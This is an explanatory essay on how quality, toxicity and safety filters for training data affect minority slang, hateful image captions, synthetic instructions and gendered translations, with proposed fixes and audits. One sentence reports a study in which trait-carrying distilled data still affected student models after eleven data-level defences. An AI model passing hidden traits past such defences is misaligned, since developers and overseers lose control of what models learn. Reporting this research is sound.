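Toxicity filters may not be the main reason queer slang is missing from training data. Veloso and colleagues compared the slang's scores in the filtering pipeline of Dolma, an open collection of training text, with how well language models predicted it. The models' performance was significantly related to the text's quality scores but not to its toxicity scores. The researchers therefore suspect that the quality filters are removing the slang, although a correlation can't prove this.

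Many developers use classifiers that rate the educational value of a web page from 0 to 5, and keep pages that score at least 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these ratings depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, and compared three classifiers' scores before and after.

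After rewriting, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for two others. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents went from failing to passing the threshold of 3. (For FineWeb-Edu, the paper gives 6% in the results and about 7% in the abstract.) Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting can also make a confusing page clearer.

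These classifiers select documents in one language rather than translation pairs, but if developers applied them before mining, a preference for encyclopedic prose would affect the mined pairs. The classifiers could remove a friendly forum post about a minority and keep a demeaning article written in a formal tone.

Filtering for quality is also a poor way to remove toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a filter to prefer text resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of all the sentences they examined but only about 10% of those that a wordlist or toxicity classifier had flagged (their text gives 6.5%). Another filter, trained on web pages popular with Reddit users, removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones.

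### Hateful captions beside harmless images

Developers also train models on pairs of images and captions from the web. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two public collections of such pairs, one with 400 million and one with about 2 billion. A hate-speech classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions sampled from the smaller collection as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of 12.8 million sampled from the larger one.

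The researchers report that the rate of hateful captions, not just their number, was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. That figure is deliberately cautious, because it compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller collection with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one. The average rates differ by about 15%.

Size itself may not be the cause. The larger collection's developers also lowered the minimum similarity required between an image and its caption from 0.30 to 0.28. The researchers suggest this and the use of lower-quality parts of the web as possible explanations.

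LAION, the group behind both collections, provides a score for how likely each image is to be unsafe. After removing pairs with a score of 0.5 or more, Birhane and colleagues found that 0.24% of the remaining captions, or 2.4 million per billion, were still probably hateful. The rate among the removed pairs was about 6%, so the image filter helps. But it can't detect a caption about sexual violence next to an ordinary photograph of a woman, and the researchers found examples much like that.

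Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues' *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023) covers the same two collections and also tests models trained on them. Models trained on the larger collection matched photographs of Black men to the label "criminal" five times as often as models trained on the smaller one, and photographs of Black women twice as often. Hateful captions may have caused this increase, but the collections differ in too many other ways to prove it.

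### What a safety check of synthetic data measures

In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked one million synthetic instructions with Llama Guard 3, which flagged 4.32% as potentially unsafe. Most of these, 3.60% of the whole set, were in the category "Specialized Advice", and no other category reached 0.2%. The researchers thought users should treat the specialised advice with care, but did not consider it directly harmful.

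A check like this sorts text by type of risk and doesn't compare answers with the facts. The classifier may put an answer with the right dose of a medicine and one with ten times that dose in the same category, specialised advice. An answer with the wrong date for a treaty fits no risk category. The 95.68% that passed could therefore contain many wrong answers, as well as thousands of biographies of disabled people that begin with "despite".

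The 4.32% also depends on the classifier. On ordinary web sentences, Stranisci and colleagues found only modest agreement between Llama Guard and the other two guardrails, with scores of 0.30 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among sentences that no training-data filter had flagged, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity or how a text represents people. A developer looking for demeaning matches would learn more from a classifier with categories like MD-Judge's, but would still not know which answers were correct.

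For distilled data, Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* reported in February 2026 that trait-carrying data still affected student models after eleven data-level defences.

### Fairer scores and separate thresholds

One reply to biased scores is to correct them. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, use a language model to write feminine, masculine and neutral versions of a translation. An ordinary quality estimation model scores each version. The larger the gap between the scores, the more weight the final score gives to a separate judgment by the language model. For sentences without a gender clue:

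B = 5 × (highest score − lowest score)

w = B / (1 + B)

final score = w × (language model's score) + (1 − w) × (original score)

In an invented example, a feminine translation scores 0.79 and the masculine version scores 0.83. The gap is 0.04, so B is 0.2 and w is about 0.17. If the language model gives the feminine translation 0.90, the translation's final score is 0.81, which passes a cut-off of 0.8.

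With CometKiwi 22 as the ordinary model, the method raised the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores across six languages from 0.985 to 0.994, where 1 is equal treatment. In Hindi sentences that revealed the person's gender, it chose the right version 74.0% of the time, up from 55.3%. Jang and colleagues tested the scores on benchmarks but didn't use them to filter training data. Running several language-model steps for each of a billion pairs would take a lot of computation, so a developer might use the method only for pairs close to the cut-off.

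Setting a separate threshold for each language takes little work. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual language model, describes a filter that removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This prevents one language from losing a far larger share of its documents than another just because its classifier gives higher scores. It doesn't correct for differences between groups within a language, and it removes 5% even from a language with hardly any toxic text.

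A developer could similarly set a lower cut-off for feminine translations in Italian, so that 75% of them survive too. Zaranis and colleagues didn't test this. Removing the same share of pairs for every identity term would also be wrong, because some terms have far more bad pairs than others. In the invented corpus, removing 5% of the group's pairs would leave most of the slurs in place. Correct pairs should have the same chance of surviving whichever group they mention.

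### Repairing pairs or adding correct ones

Repairing a bad pair keeps the rest of the sentence, which matters most for languages with little text. The closest direct test of repair used text in only one language. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared two ways of handling the 3.39% of sentences in a small training corpus that were toxic or hateful. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite these sentences in one version of the corpus, aiming to preserve their meaning, and deleted them in the other. They then trained small language models on each version.

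Rewriting toxic sentences slightly improved the models' performance but reduced their bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the larger model introduced its own biases. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount without reducing bias as much, so the drop in bias came from removing toxic text rather than from having less text.

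This favors deletion, but the rewriting model had to soften whole sentences. An auditor can often correct a translation pair by replacing one slur with the group's neutral name. A person or a dictionary can supply that name, which avoids importing another model's style. Faithfully translated insults should stay as they are.

Adding correct pairs has some experimental support. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on them almost eliminated a planted mistranslation. But the slur appears in 120 of the invented group's 370 pairs, and a developer who deleted none of these would need to add 2,030 correct pairs to bring its share down to 5%. It makes more sense to delete or repair the 120 bad pairs first, then add correct pairs for any term that the filter has left with very few.

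Dorn and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the classifiers themselves, which is to train them on more text written by members of marginalized groups. They didn't test it.

### Checking the deleted pairs

Whatever the filter, a developer can save the deleted pairs and have people read some of them for each identity term. The studies of women's and transgender people's mentions show that this kind of measurement can reveal a bias, although it doesn't correct one. The most useful figure is the share of correct pairs that the filter removed:

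wrongful removal rate = correct pairs removed / all correct pairs before filtering

The classifier deleted 100 of the group's 250 correct pairs, or 40%. If it removes only 2% of correct pairs in the corpus as a whole, something is wrong with how it treats the group's name. A reader could notice this by checking a few of the group's 112 deleted pairs. Since 100 of them were correct, a random sample of 30 would contain about 27 good translations.

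The same check is useful for pairs that a developer selects by data attribution, because those methods confused refusals with harmful answers in Jiao and colleagues' tests. If most of the deleted pairs for a term are correct, the developer can restore them and handle that term manually.
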